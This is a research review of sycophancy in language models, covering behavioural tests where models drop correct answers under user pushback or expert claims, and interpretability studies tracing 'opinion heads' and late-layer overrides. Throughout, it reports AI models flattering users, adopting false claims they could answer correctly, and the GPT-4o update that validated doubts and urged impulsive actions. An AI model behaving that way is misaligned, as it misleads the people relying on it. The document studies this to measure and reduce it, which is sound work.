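# Sycophancy and retained knowledge in language models: the evidence from internal representations

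## Sycophancy, and what it would mean for a model to know better

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with users, or to flatter them, more than the facts or the quality of their work warrant. In everyday use the word mainly refers to flattery. The dictionary entries collected in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describe insincere praise of powerful people, usually for some advantage. In research on language models, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) note in *BASIL*, most studies examine conformity of opinion, where a model adopts a judgment the user has expressed. The problem drew wide public attention in April 2025, when OpenAI began to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, three days after completing its release. It did so because the updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025),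 also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Sycophantic agreement means agreeing with a user's false claim on a question that the model answers correctly when asked neutrally. Sycophantic praise means rating the user, or the user's work, too highly. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) describes agreement as adopting a position and praise as evaluating it, or its author, positively. A reply can praise without agreeing, for example by calling a question brilliant and then correcting the mistake in it. A model can also give way to pushback, dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it without offering another ("Are you sure?"). *Room to Reconsider* (2026) points out that most studies count only the correct answers a model abandons, although pushback can also prompt it to correct a wrong one, particularly if it is allowed to reason at some length before answering.

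Agreeing with false claims, overpraising a user's work and validating a user's moral views may have little in common inside the network. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found no consistent evidence that the first shares a mechanism with either of the others. Agreement on factual questions allows the clearest test of whether a model "knows better", because there is a right answer to look for.

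A user writes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and asks what the model thinks. The model agrees, but when asked the same question with no opinion attached, it answers Canberra. The neutral question serves as a knowledge check. It shows that the model can answer correctly, which rules out plain ignorance as the cause of the wrong reply. The user's remark is a stated opinion, a form of pressure in which the user names or describes the answer they believe. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines genuine agreement as agreement with a true claim and sycophantic agreement as agreement with a false one. If the user had written Canberra, the model's agreement would have been genuine. The paper analyses only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt.

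The knowledge check covers only one run of the network, on one prompt. Because the network computes every run afresh, the check doesn't show what happened in the run where the prompt included the user's opinion.

### Four accounts of the same reply

The simplest account is blind agreement. Training has taught the model to please, and the network has no truth signal, meaning an internal signal that distinguishes true claims from false ones, or at least none that responds to what users assert. The model can still answer "Canberra" when asked neutrally for Australia's capital, but it does not use that ability when a user makes an assertion. If this is right, the network should process a user's "Sydney" and a user's "Canberra" alike, apart from the difference in the names.

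*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) claims that the evidence favours a second account, registered and overridden, over blind agreement. On this account, the network marks the Sydney claim as false, much as it would mark the bare statement, but later components produce agreement anyway. The account predicts that the truth signal persists during the sycophantic reply but stops determining the answer at some later stage. The distinction matters in practice because a model that cannot detect the error needs better training in detecting it, whereas a model that does detect it already contains a signal that a monitor might read.

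A third possibility is redirected retrieval, in which the user's opinion steers the look-up so that the model never retrieves the correct answer in that run. In a neutral run, a preference for Canberra builds up as the network processes the question, but it fails to form when Sydney is already in the prompt. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern, though a model in this condition has no retrieved answer to override, despite the paper's title. The account fits stated opinions better than pushback, because "Are you sure?" doesn't name another city that could redirect the look-up.

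On the account of revised belief, the model takes the user's word as evidence. That is often reasonable, and Bayes' rule gives a standard for how far it should go. Let X be the proposition that Sydney is the capital and E the event that the user says so:

P(X | E) = P(E | X) P(X) / [ P(E | X) P(X) + P(E | not X) (1 − P(X)) ]

Suppose the model assigns a 2% probability to Sydney being Australia's capital. Suppose also that users would name Sydney 90% of the time if it were the capital and, because the mistake is common, 10% of the time if it were not. After a user names Sydney, the probability should rise to 0.018 / 0.116, or about 16%. That is nearly eight times the original probability, but still too low to justify answering "Sydney". On this account, sycophantic agreement comes from giving a weak source too much weight.

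If a model agrees with a user because it has revised its belief, other sources should sway it too, and more credible sources should sway it more. Shapira and colleagues tested this on four frontier models. The same false answer swayed the models far more often when the prompt attributed it to an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user, and it made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the reply. Revised belief fits less well with the finding that these models followed an unsupported claim more often from the user than from a neutral third party. It also fits less well with the results of Wang and colleagues, who studied seven smaller and older models and found that a user's professed expertise hardly changed how often the model agreed. Atwell and colleagues build the difference between user and third party into their measure of sycophancy.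 They count only how much more an opinion shifts the model when the user holds it than when an unnamed third party does.

Both accounts could be true. A model might register the error on easy questions and revise its belief on hard ones, or it might respond differently to a stated opinion than to pushback.

### What counts as a belief

"Belief" here means only information that can be read from the model's activations, affects its outputs, and stays stable across contexts. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text, unlike its weights, which are fixed during training.

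Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give a fuller version with four requirements, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the representation should be right on matters where the model ought to be right.
- Coherence: if the network marks "Canberra is the capital" as true, it should mark "Canberra is not the capital" as false, and rewording should not matter.
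- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work for capitals, medicines and arithmetic.
- Use: the representation should help determine what the model outputs.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a technique reads truth from a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein report from earlier work that one such technique scored over 80% on common facts, but fell to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences. It had evidently picked up some property that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

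Stability is the hardest condition to test. A belief can change, but its reading should not change just because the wording differs or the conversation gets longer. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on activations from Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then tracked its readings through role-playing conversations. The readings stayed stable for generic questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, but reversed for questions on the topic under discussion, such as whether the model has conscious experiences. Answers first classified as factual were later classified as non-factual. Either the model's belief had changed, as the account of revised belief holds, or the classifier's reading had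 changed meaning. The stable results on generic questions are evidence that the readings had not lost their meaning altogether, but the readings could still have lost it for the topic under discussion.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that stated answers also drift, with a 54.7% shift in the stated beliefs of GPT-5, since superseded, after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a model's support for a statement persists across the other statements it accepts. Across 12 models, the median score was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The Australian example may therefore be an easy case, and a model that retains the fact about Canberra under pressure might not retain a dosage.

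This evidence does not establish awareness or intent. Pandey uses "lying" to mean a measurable signal that separates true from false assertions, and says explicitly that this is not a claim about knowing in the felt sense. Atwell and colleagues are more cautious still, using a model's "belief" to mean only the probability it gives when asked. Saying that a model "knows better" means that it holds usable information that its reply contradicts.

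### The tools

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, it carries a vector (a list of numbers) through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream. In the Australian example, the last position before the answer matters most because the model computes its next word from the final vector there.

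An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. If the user's "Sydney" influences the reply, attention heads must have carried information about it from the user's sentence to the position where the model forms its answer.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Researchers might train one on plain statements, half of them true and half false, and then apply it to the model's activations when a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If the probe classifies the claim as false, the activations contain information about whether the claim is true, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information.

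A direction is a vector in activation space along which a property varies. Researchers usually compute one by subtracting the average activation of one group from that of another, as in d = (mean activation for true statements) − (mean activation for false statements). Doing the same with replies that agree and replies that disagree with the user gives a candidate for an agreement signal, meaning an internal signal that distinguishes agreeing with the user from disagreeing, regardless of the truth.

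The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into answer probabilities, as if the network stopped there. It applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix W to that layer's vector h: p = softmax(W · Norm(h)), where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Comparing the probabilities of Canberra and Sydney at each layer shows whether Canberra's was ever higher.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which ones change the answer. A researcher saves one layer's activations from the neutral question and inserts them at the same layer in the run where the user says Sydney. If the model then answers Canberra, the difference between the two runs at that layer affects its reply.

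Ablation removes a component's output, or one direction in that output, to see what depends on it. Suppose that ablating a few attention heads makes the model agree more often with a user who says Australia's capital is Sydney, but the model still answers Canberra when asked neutrally. Those heads then matter for resisting the user's claim but not for recalling the capital.

Steering changes a model's behaviour during generation by replacing its hidden state h with h′ = h + αd, where d is a direction in the model's representation space. The size of α sets the strength of the change, and its sign determines whether d is added or subtracted. Subtracting an agreement direction should make the model less likely to accept a user's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may also make the model less likely to agree with a user who correctly says the capital is Canberra.

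Probes and the logit lens only read the network, so they bear on whether information is present. Patching, ablation and steering intervene in it, which is what the condition about affecting outputs requires. Applied to the run in which the model says Sydney, the tools should give different results under the four accounts:

| Account | Truth probe on the user's claim | Logit lens | Interventions |
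|---|---|---|---|
| Blind agreement | Does not separate it from a true claim | No firm prediction | No truth signal for the user's claim to strengthen |
| Registered and overridden | Marks it as false | Canberra gains ground, then Sydney overtakes it late | Blocking the late stage restores Canberra |
| Redirected retrieval | No firm prediction | Canberra never takes a clear lead | Neutral activations from the look-up stage restore Canberra |
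| Revised belief | Marks it as true, or as less clearly false | Sydney gains more when the source looks more reliable | Reducing deference also reduces the uptake of good corrections |

Two of these rows can hold at once. A model could represent "the capital is Sydney" as false without having "Canberra" ready as the answer, just as a person can be sure that a name is wrong without recalling the right one. A probe could therefore detect the user's error in a run where the logit lens never shows Canberra ahead. A study that uses only a probe and one that uses only the logit lens can reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

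### Agreement worth keeping

Suppose a model retains the knowledge that Canberra is Australia's capital while agreeing with a user who says it is Sydney. Turning down the signal behind this agreement could correct the error, but it might also make the model less likely to agree with a user who correctly says Canberra. The model's replies to the two users may differ only in the name of the city, and Vennemeyer and colleagues remark that one might expect a single overactive agreement feature behind both.

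Sycophancy can be hard to distinguish from accepting a valid correction, since users are sometimes right when the model is wrong. When Shapira and colleagues selected 1,000 weights that support sycophancy and, separately, 1,000 that support updating on reliable sources, about a third appeared in both sets. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) observes that politeness and cooperative dialogue can also resemble sycophancy and still be beneficial. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) treats sycophancy as a failure at the boundary between social alignment and epistemic integrity.

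Anyone with an answer key can tell the two Australian replies apart. Most user claims have no answer key, so we would have to use the model's activations to tell such replies apart. If the same signals are also present in wanted agreement, can the activations show when agreement is unwanted?

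## Evidence from answers given with and without pressure

In behavioural studies, researchers run the knowledge check, add pressure from a user, and count the answers that change. This method needs only the model's output, so it works on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot read.

### The standard tests

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for most later work in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In their pushback test, the researchers asked a question, replied to the answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and, after the assistant responded, asked for its final answer. In one example, GPT-4 correctly names China as the largest rice producer of 2020, then apologises and switches to India. They counted apologies separately from changed answers, since an assistant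 can apologise and still keep its answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) still uses this challenge on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions.

Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of a user's stated opinion by adding a remark to the question that the user thinks a certain answer is right but is really not sure. Suggesting a wrong answer lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2, while GPT-4 was the most robust. Because this result compares averages, it doesn't identify the individual questions that a model knew. Their poem test avoids this problem by using 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly. In 300 prompts, they credited the poems to the wrong poets and asked for an analysis. The assistants frequently repeated the false attribution without correcting it.

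A model that changes its answer under pressure can be correcting a mistake. Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, therefore distinguished progressive yielding, a change from a wrong answer to the right one, from regressive yielding, a change from the right answer to a wrong one. They challenged answers to mathematical and medical questions with rebuttals of four strengths. The weakest only contradicted the model, the second added a claim of expertise, the third added a justification, and the strongest added a fabricated citation. Of 15,345 responses, 43.52% showed progressive yielding and 14.66% showed regressive yielding.

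About three quarters of the changes thus improved the answer, yet both kinds of change count towards the overall sycophancy rate. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this counts a model as failing when it corrects itself after a valid challenge. The regressive rate of 14.66% is also easy to misread because it is a share of all responses, including those where the initial answer was wrong. If half of the initial answers had been right, the models would have changed 29% of their correct answers to incorrect ones. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to three small open models and found regressive rates of 42.6% for SmolLM3, 45.7% for Tülu 3 and 67.9% for OLMo 3. They define the rate as how often a model moves from an initially correct answer to an incorrect one, so their figures probably have a different denominator from the 14.66%.

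Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni ran a larger comparison in *PARROT*, giving 22 models 1,302 four-option MMLU questions. Each model answered every question twice, in separate runs with identical settings. The second prompt added a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician, confidently endorsing a wrong option that the researchers had picked at random. The share of questions on which a model chose the expert's option ranged from 4% for GPT-5 to 94% for Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model.

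That share includes questions the model would have got wrong anyway. GPT-5 chose the expert's option 47 times, but on 35 of those questions it had already chosen the same option when asked neutrally, and on five more it had chosen a different wrong one. It had answered the other seven correctly, so only those could be sycophantic agreement in the sense used here.

### What a correct neutral answer leaves open

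Even those seven may not reflect knowledge, because a correct answer to a multiple-choice question can be a lucky guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of a set of four-option questions and guesses blindly on the other 40%. A quarter of the guesses succeed, so the model passes the knowledge check on 70% of the questions, and one in seven of those passes is a guess. If it then kept every answer it knew and took the user's suggestion wherever it had guessed, a study would find that it gave up about 14% of its correct answers, even though it never agreed with the user against its own knowledge.

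More generally, if a model knows a share k of the answers and there are n options, the share of guesses among its passes is

[(1 − k)/n] / [k + (1 − k)/n]

With four options, blind guessing produces one right answer for every three wrong ones, so dividing a model's errors by three gives a rough estimate of its lucky guesses. The last column of the table gives this estimate for six of the models that Çelebi and colleagues tested. The counts of correct and abandoned answers follow from their classification of individual answers.

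| Model | Chose the expert's option (all questions) | Correct when asked neutrally | Of those, switched to the expert's option | Estimated lucky guesses among the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4% | 1,201 | 7 (0.6%) | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 1,156 | 73 (6%) | 49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18% | 843 | 57 (7%) | 153 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 44% | 1,048 | 386 (37%) | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 80% | 939 | 698 (74%) | 121 |
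| Qwen 2.5-1.5B | 94% | 573 | 530 (92%) | 243 |

Lucky guesses could account for all the correct answers that GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini abandoned under pressure from the expert, but not for all of GPT-4's, because it abandoned several hundred more than it is likely to have guessed. The estimate of lucky guesses could be too low, because a model that can rule out one or two of the four options will guess right more than a quarter of the time. It could also be too high, because a model with a firm misconception will answer wrongly without guessing.

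Models are much less likely to answer open-ended questions correctly by luck. Çelebi and colleagues asked three models 100 such questions from GPQA, a difficult question set. GPT-4 adopted the false claim on 63% of the questions, but it had answered only 18% correctly to begin with, so in most of these cases it was not going against something it knew. GPT-5 adopted the claim on 14%, and its accuracy rose slightly, from 58% to 61%.

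The check is also sensitive to wording. If a model's answer changes whenever a question is rephrased, it may change between the neutral run and the pressured run even if the user's opinion has no effect. The MMLU results allow a crude test of this, because the expert endorses only one of the three wrong options. GPT-4o-mini switched from the correct answer to the expert's option 57 times and to one of the other two wrong options 30 times. If those 30 switches were random, about 15 switches to the expert's option would also be expected by chance, roughly a quarter of the 57. For GPT-4 the numbers are 698 and 3, so instability explains almost none of its switches to the expert's option.

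Asking the neutral question in several wordings, with the options in a different order each time, would remove many unstable answers and most guesses. A model guessing at random among four options would pass two independent checks one time in 16. In the example above, a second check would cut the share of passes that are guesses from one in seven to one in 25. Repeating the same prompt would not help much, because at the usual test settings the model picks its most probable answer each time.

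That setting also hides how narrowly the correct answer won. With four options, an answer can come first with a probability barely above 25%. Çelebi and colleagues argue that models conform most where they are least certain, and some of their results support this. GPT-4 followed the expert on 98% of questions about global facts but on only 43% in elementary mathematics. On international law, however, they report a follow rate of 94% despite a baseline accuracy of 85%, which is hard to explain by weak knowledge. Sharma and colleagues also asked their assistants, in a separate turn, how confident they were. The assistants sometimes gave up correct answers even when they had rated their confidence very high.

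### When yielding is reasonable

If the revised-belief account is right, some of these switches are reasonable. The user's assertion in the Australian example was too weak as evidence to justify changing the answer, but an assertion from a more credible speaker can justify it.

Counting changed answers does not show how much credit a model should give an unverified claim. Suppose a model gives 90% probability to option A, which is correct, 5% to option B, and 5% to the other two options combined. A user who claims to be a physician then says the answer is B. If such users are right 90% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over the other options, the statement is 0.9 / 0.033 = 27 times as likely if B is right as if A is right. The odds of B against A go from 5:90 to 135:90, or three to two in favour of B. A rational reasoner would switch to B and lose marks on a sycophancy benchmark.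 If such users are right only half the time, the factor drops from 27 to 3, and A remains favoured by six to one.

Pushback carries less information because it names no alternative. If users say "Are you sure?" twice as often after a wrong answer as after a right one, a model that was 90% confident should still be 82% confident after being asked. Dropping a well-known fact at that point is hard to justify as a response to evidence, so this objection explains the pushback results less well than the results with experts.

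Yang and colleagues cite the Bayesian study by Atwell and colleagues to argue that rational updating does not fully explain sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues asked six models questions with uncertain answers, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was morally acceptable. They asked each model for the probability of an outcome before and after seeing a piece of evidence, and for the probability of that evidence if the outcome occurred and if it did not. They used Bayes' rule to calculate from the model's own estimates what its updated probability should have been. They then asked about the outcome again, adding a prediction attributed either to the user or to another person identified only by a common first name.

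Every model moved further towards a prediction when it came from the user than when it came from another person. With the probability requested once, the extra movement ranged from 0.07 in log-odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. Starting from 50%, that would take Claude to 52% and Llama to 76%. Since the prompt gives no reason to think the user is better informed than the other person, the extra movement looks like deference rather than learning. Its share of each model's total movement varies a great deal. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.32 for the other person and by only 0.08 more for the user, so about four fifths of its movement did not depend on the prediction coming from the user.

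The comparison with Bayes' rule gave mixed results. Where a model had already moved further than its own estimates justified, the user's opinion generally increased the error. Where it had moved too little, the opinion usually brought it closer to the right probability, which Atwell and colleagues regard as an accident. However, this standard counts the separate piece of evidence and gives the user's opinion no weight, when the dispute is about whether that opinion deserves any. The case against rational updating therefore rests mostly on the gap between the user and the other person, and that gap comes from uncertain judgements rather than facts on which the models had passed a knowledge check.

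For factual questions, the best evidence comes from Shapira and colleagues, and it partly supports the objection. They told models that a source was right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time, and the models adopted its false answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. When the user backed one wrong answer and a more trustworthy source backed another, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. Blind agreement with the user would not produce this pattern.

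However, a model can adjust for a source's reliability in the right direction and still accept far too many or too few suggestions. In half of a mixed set of questions, the suggestion was correct and the model's own answer was wrong. Across the whole set, Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of those from credible sources, while Claude Opus 5 accepted 21% and 27%. Even if every suggestion Opus 5 accepted from a credible source was a valid correction, it rejected nearly half of the valid ones, though it appears much less sycophantic than Sonnet 5. A model may yield rarely because it has good judgement or because it is stubborn, and a test containing only false suggestions cannot distinguish the two.

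### Knowledge in a different run

Suppose a study has ruled out guesses, unstable answers and reasonable updating, and the model answers "Canberra" under every neutral wording but "Sydney" after the user's remark. All four accounts of sycophantic agreement still predict both answers.

Output probabilities do not show whether a model that gives in to pressure has revised its belief or has kept it and overridden it late in the computation. GPT-4 was on average more confident in the wrong answers it gave under pressure (94.8%) than it had been in its correct ones (86.9%), and Çelebi and colleagues interpret this as a reversal of what the model holds to be true. But these probabilities come from the very end of the computation, so a late override could raise them just as a revised belief could.

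A better test that still relies only on the model's answers is to hide the reply from the user, since a model that knows better and agrees only to please has no reason to agree in private. As the previous section mentioned, Shapira and colleagues found that this made little difference. They also checked that the models understood who would see the reply, using a side task in which the best choice depended on the audience. The result is evidence against the idea that models deliberately put on agreement for the user, but training could still have given them a habit of overriding what they know, whoever is reading.

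Pushback tests provide evidence of knowledge from slightly closer to the moment the model yields, because its own correct answer is still in the conversation. The word "Canberra" is then among the inputs, though the network may no longer treat it as the right answer. The poem tests provide less direct evidence, because an assistant that can name John Donne when asked who wrote "Song" may never retrieve the author's name when asked to analyse the poem. In all these cases, the model's behaviour shows that the knowledge was available in another context. Only the network's activations during the sycophantic answer can show whether the knowledge was active then.

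## Evidence from tracing the user's opinion through the network

Researchers can compare a sycophantic run with a neutral run of the same question, layer by layer, to find where the two diverge and which components cause the difference. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used this approach on a related failure in *Overthinking the Truth*. They placed worked examples with wrong answers in the prompt and decoded the model's prediction from its intermediate layers. Wrong and correct examples had similar effects in the early layers. The two conditions diverged at a "critical layer", after which accuracy with the wrong examples fell progressively. Certain heads in the late layers attended to the false information and copied it, and ablating them reduced the effect. With wrong examples in the prompt, predictions decoded partway through the network were more accurate than the final output, as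 expected if late layers override a correct answer.

### When the preference forms

Wang and colleagues gave seven open models of similar size the multiple-choice questions in MMLU, each preceded by a user's opinion such as "I believe the right answer is B". The suggested answer was always a randomly chosen wrong option. On average the models chose it 63.7% of the time, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. As in the comparison by Çelebi and colleagues, these rates include questions that a model would have got wrong anyway.

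To see when the preference for the user's answer forms, the researchers applied the logit lens to two of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They converted each layer's logits (raw scores before softmax) for the four options into a Decision Score:

DS(x) = (l_x − l_min) / (l_max − l_min + ε)

Here l_x is the logit of option x, l_min and l_max are the lowest and highest of the four logits, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a layer gives A = 2, B = 5, C = 1 and D = 4. The range is 4, so the Decision Scores are 0.25 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C and 0.75 for D. Softmax over the same logits gives B about 70%, D 26%, A 3% and C 1%, so the Decision Score makes D look much closer to B than the probabilities do. The score also ignores scale, so logits of 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.04 give the same four scores even though they barely favor any option. A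 single early-layer score therefore means little, and the scores are informative only when averaged over many questions.

In Llama, the average scores of the correct option and the user's option stay close together through the first ten layers, whether or not the prompt includes an opinion. Between about layers 16 and 19, the correct option pulls ahead if the prompt has no opinion, and the user's option pulls ahead if it has one. Wang and colleagues place the turning point near layer 19 of 32 in Llama and at layer 22 in Qwen.

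The curve for the correct option when the user has stated a wrong opinion is the most informative about retained knowledge. On average, the model never strongly prefers the correct option at any layer, which fits redirected retrieval better than the override that Wang and colleagues describe. A late override should resemble the pattern that Halawi and colleagues found with false examples. However, the average could hide a minority of questions on which the correct option led for a layer or two.

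Wang and colleagues then used activation patching to test for cause and effect. They patched the layer where the neutral and opinion runs differed most in their output probabilities, which for Llama was layer 32. Inserting the neutral activation into the opinion run cut agreement by 36%, and the reverse swap raised agreement in the neutral run to 47%. They conclude that late-layer representations cause sycophancy. But layer 32 is Llama's last, and after it the network only converts the activation into word probabilities. Swapping activations there is close to swapping one finished answer for the other, so it doesn't show where the sycophantic answer came from. The 47% supports this reading, since the same model agrees with users 46% to 49% of the time when they state an opinion and their level of expertise.

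### Separating the opinion from the answer

To locate the source of sycophancy, an experiment has to distinguish the user's opinion from the answer it produces. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this with three versions of each question. In the Australian example, with Sydney as option B and Canberra as option D, the plain version would contain no opinion, and the model would answer D. In the deceptive version, the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", and the model answers B. The label-swapped version contains no opinion but swaps the letters for Sydney and Canberra, so a model that follows the text correctly answers B. The model's letter changes from D to B in both altered versions, but only the deceptive version contains an opinion. A component that matters in both is involved in finding an answer, while one that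 matters only in the deceptive version is probably involved in processing the opinion.

The researchers started with 2,476 MMLU questions from the natural sciences, medicine and engineering, and kept those that passed four screens:

1. The model gives the correct option the highest score in the plain run.
2. It follows the correct text when that option exchanges letters with each of the three wrong options in turn.
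3. It follows the correct text when the texts change places and the letters stay where they are.
4. At least one of the three wrong options, stated as the user's opinion, outscores the correct answer.

The second and third screens add six checks to the first. A model that was guessing, with an independent even chance of passing each of the six, would pass the first three screens on only one question in 256. This largely removes the lucky guesses that complicate behavioural studies. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 32.8% of the questions that passed the first three screens also passed the fourth. A question passed the fourth if any of three wrong opinions changed the answer, and the researchers then used the opinion with the strongest effect. Their findings therefore describe the questions on which a wrong opinion most easily changes the model's answer, which may not be the facts it knows best.

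The logit lens results were much like the earlier ones. Up to layer 16, all four options stayed near 25% (chance) in both the plain and the deceptive run. From layer 17, the correct option rose in the plain run and the user's option rose in the deceptive run. Chen and colleagues call this step answer retrieval, in which the network writes a candidate answer at the last token in a form the logit lens can decode.

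The opinion could have reached the last token earlier in a form that the logit lens cannot read. To check, the researchers copied the last token's residual stream from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far this restored the original answer:

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

Δ is the logit of the plain run's answer minus the logit of the changed answer, and the target is the run that receives the patch. Suppose Canberra's logit is 4 above Sydney's in the plain run and 2 below it in the deceptive run. If patching one layer puts Canberra's logit 1 above Sydney's, recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect on Δ, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's Δ.

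In the label-swapped run, recovery stayed near zero until layer 17 and then jumped. In the deceptive run it began to rise around layer 12, so by then the last token holds something that pushes the model towards the user's answer, several layers before the network retrieves any answer. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same order of events, with retrieval starting at layers 18 and 28. This is better evidence for redirected retrieval than the logit lens alone, because it shows that the opinion arrives before retrieval and affects what follows.

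### Opinion heads and answer retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues repeated the patching for one attention head at a time. Before layer 17, a head's effect in the deceptive run correlated only weakly with its effect in the label-swapped run (0.26). The strongest of these early heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion, so the researchers call them opinion heads. The heads from layer 17 onwards are the answer retrieval heads. Their effects in the two runs correlated strongly (0.85), as one would expect of heads that retrieve an answer whatever the reason for it.

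In Llama, a few opinion heads account for most of the effect. Restoring the plain-run output of the four strongest reduced the share of sycophantic answers from 100% (by design) to 13.5%. The signal is more spread out in the other two models, where restoring ten heads reduced the share to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

The researchers also trained probes on the output of the strongest heads of each kind, to test whether it encoded the correct option or the one the user had named. In the deceptive run, the opinion heads strongly encoded the user's option but not the correct one. In the plain run, they encoded neither. The answer retrieval heads strongly encoded the correct option in the plain run and the user's option in the deceptive run. If the model had first retrieved Canberra and then overruled it, the heads that normally deliver Canberra should still have delivered it in the deceptive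 run, rather than Sydney.

Ablating a single opinion head, which means setting its output to zero, restored the correct answer on up to 44% of the sycophantic questions in Llama, while accuracy on the plain questions fell by at most 6 points. The best single head restored 16% in Mistral and 18% in Gemma, with accuracy on the plain questions falling by up to about 5 points. Ablation tests something slightly different from patching, because it removes a head's whole output, whereas patching replaces only the part that the opinion changed.

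The ablation result is evidence about retained knowledge as well as treatment. With one channel ablated, the network found the correct answer to many of the questions even though the user's wrong opinion was still in the prompt. The knowledge needed to answer them must therefore have been available in that run, although the network had not retrieved it at the last token before the ablation. In the Australian example, "knows better" would mean that the model could still have retrieved Canberra, not that it retrieved Canberra and then said Sydney.

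The opinion heads seem to carry a pointer to the user's choice, not the answer itself. Chen and colleagues tested this with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that the model answers in its own words. They took a head's output from a run in which the user gave a wrong answer and inserted it into a run on an unrelated question. An answer retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer much more probable in the second run, while the increase from an opinion head's output was only about a fifth as large. It was as if the opinion head had carried something like "the answer this user named", which loses its meaning in another conversation. The comparison is indirect, however, because an early head's output passes through more layers before it reaches the reply, which could also weaken its effect.

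Simple copying might explain the original result. Chen and colleagues began the model's reply for it with "I believe the answer is (", the same words the user had just used, so a mechanism that continues repeated text would supply the user's letter without any deference. Networks do contain such components, known as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. None of the ten strongest opinion heads in Llama met both of the standard criteria for one. The researchers also had users describe their answer without using any of its words, for example by referring to hydrogen as the lightest element. Largely the same heads carried the opinion, as they did in free-form questions and in conversations where the user rejected a correct answer and named another:

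| Form of pressure | Compared with | Correlation of early heads' effects | Shared among the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion on a free-form question | Opinion naming a letter in a single turn | 0.85 | 8 |
| Opinion naming another answer after the model's first reply | Opinion naming a letter in a single turn | 0.73 | 8 |
| Opinion describing the answer | Opinion naming a letter in a single turn | 0.86 | 8 |
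| Pushback with no alternative | Opinion naming another answer after the model's first reply | 0.27 | 4 |

These figures are for Llama. All the opinions tested were false, and the method for finding opinion heads does not ensure that the heads respond to falsehood. Chen and colleagues contrast these heads with the ones Pandey found by comparing correct with incorrect opinions, which they think probably reflect truthfulness.

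### How persuasion redirects the look-up

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) examines the retrieval stage more closely, in cases where the user argues for their answer. Each of 489 factual questions came with nine appeals for the same wrong answer, three based on logic, three on credibility and three on emotion. Among questions that a model answered correctly without an appeal, the share of wrong answers under persuasion ranged from 34% for Gemma 3 12B to 63% for OLMo 2 7B, even though the models were instructed to prioritise factual accuracy over agreeing with the user.

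In each of the four models tested, one or two attention heads in the middle layers had an outsized effect. Restoring the neutral output of one head in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average. Sun and colleagues call these decision heads and show that they do little more than copy. When the researchers restored only the Llama head's attention pattern, without changing the information available to it, they still gained 42 of the 47 points. The appeal thus works mainly by shifting the head's attention from one option to another.

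In the output of a decision head, the four options form four separate clusters. When an appeal succeeds, the output jumps from the correct option's cluster to the promoted option's. If confidence were lost gradually, outputs would drift through the space between the clusters. The jump does not rule out a revised belief, since a small change in the evidence can reverse a close decision, but it means that the final choice gives little indication of how close the decision was.

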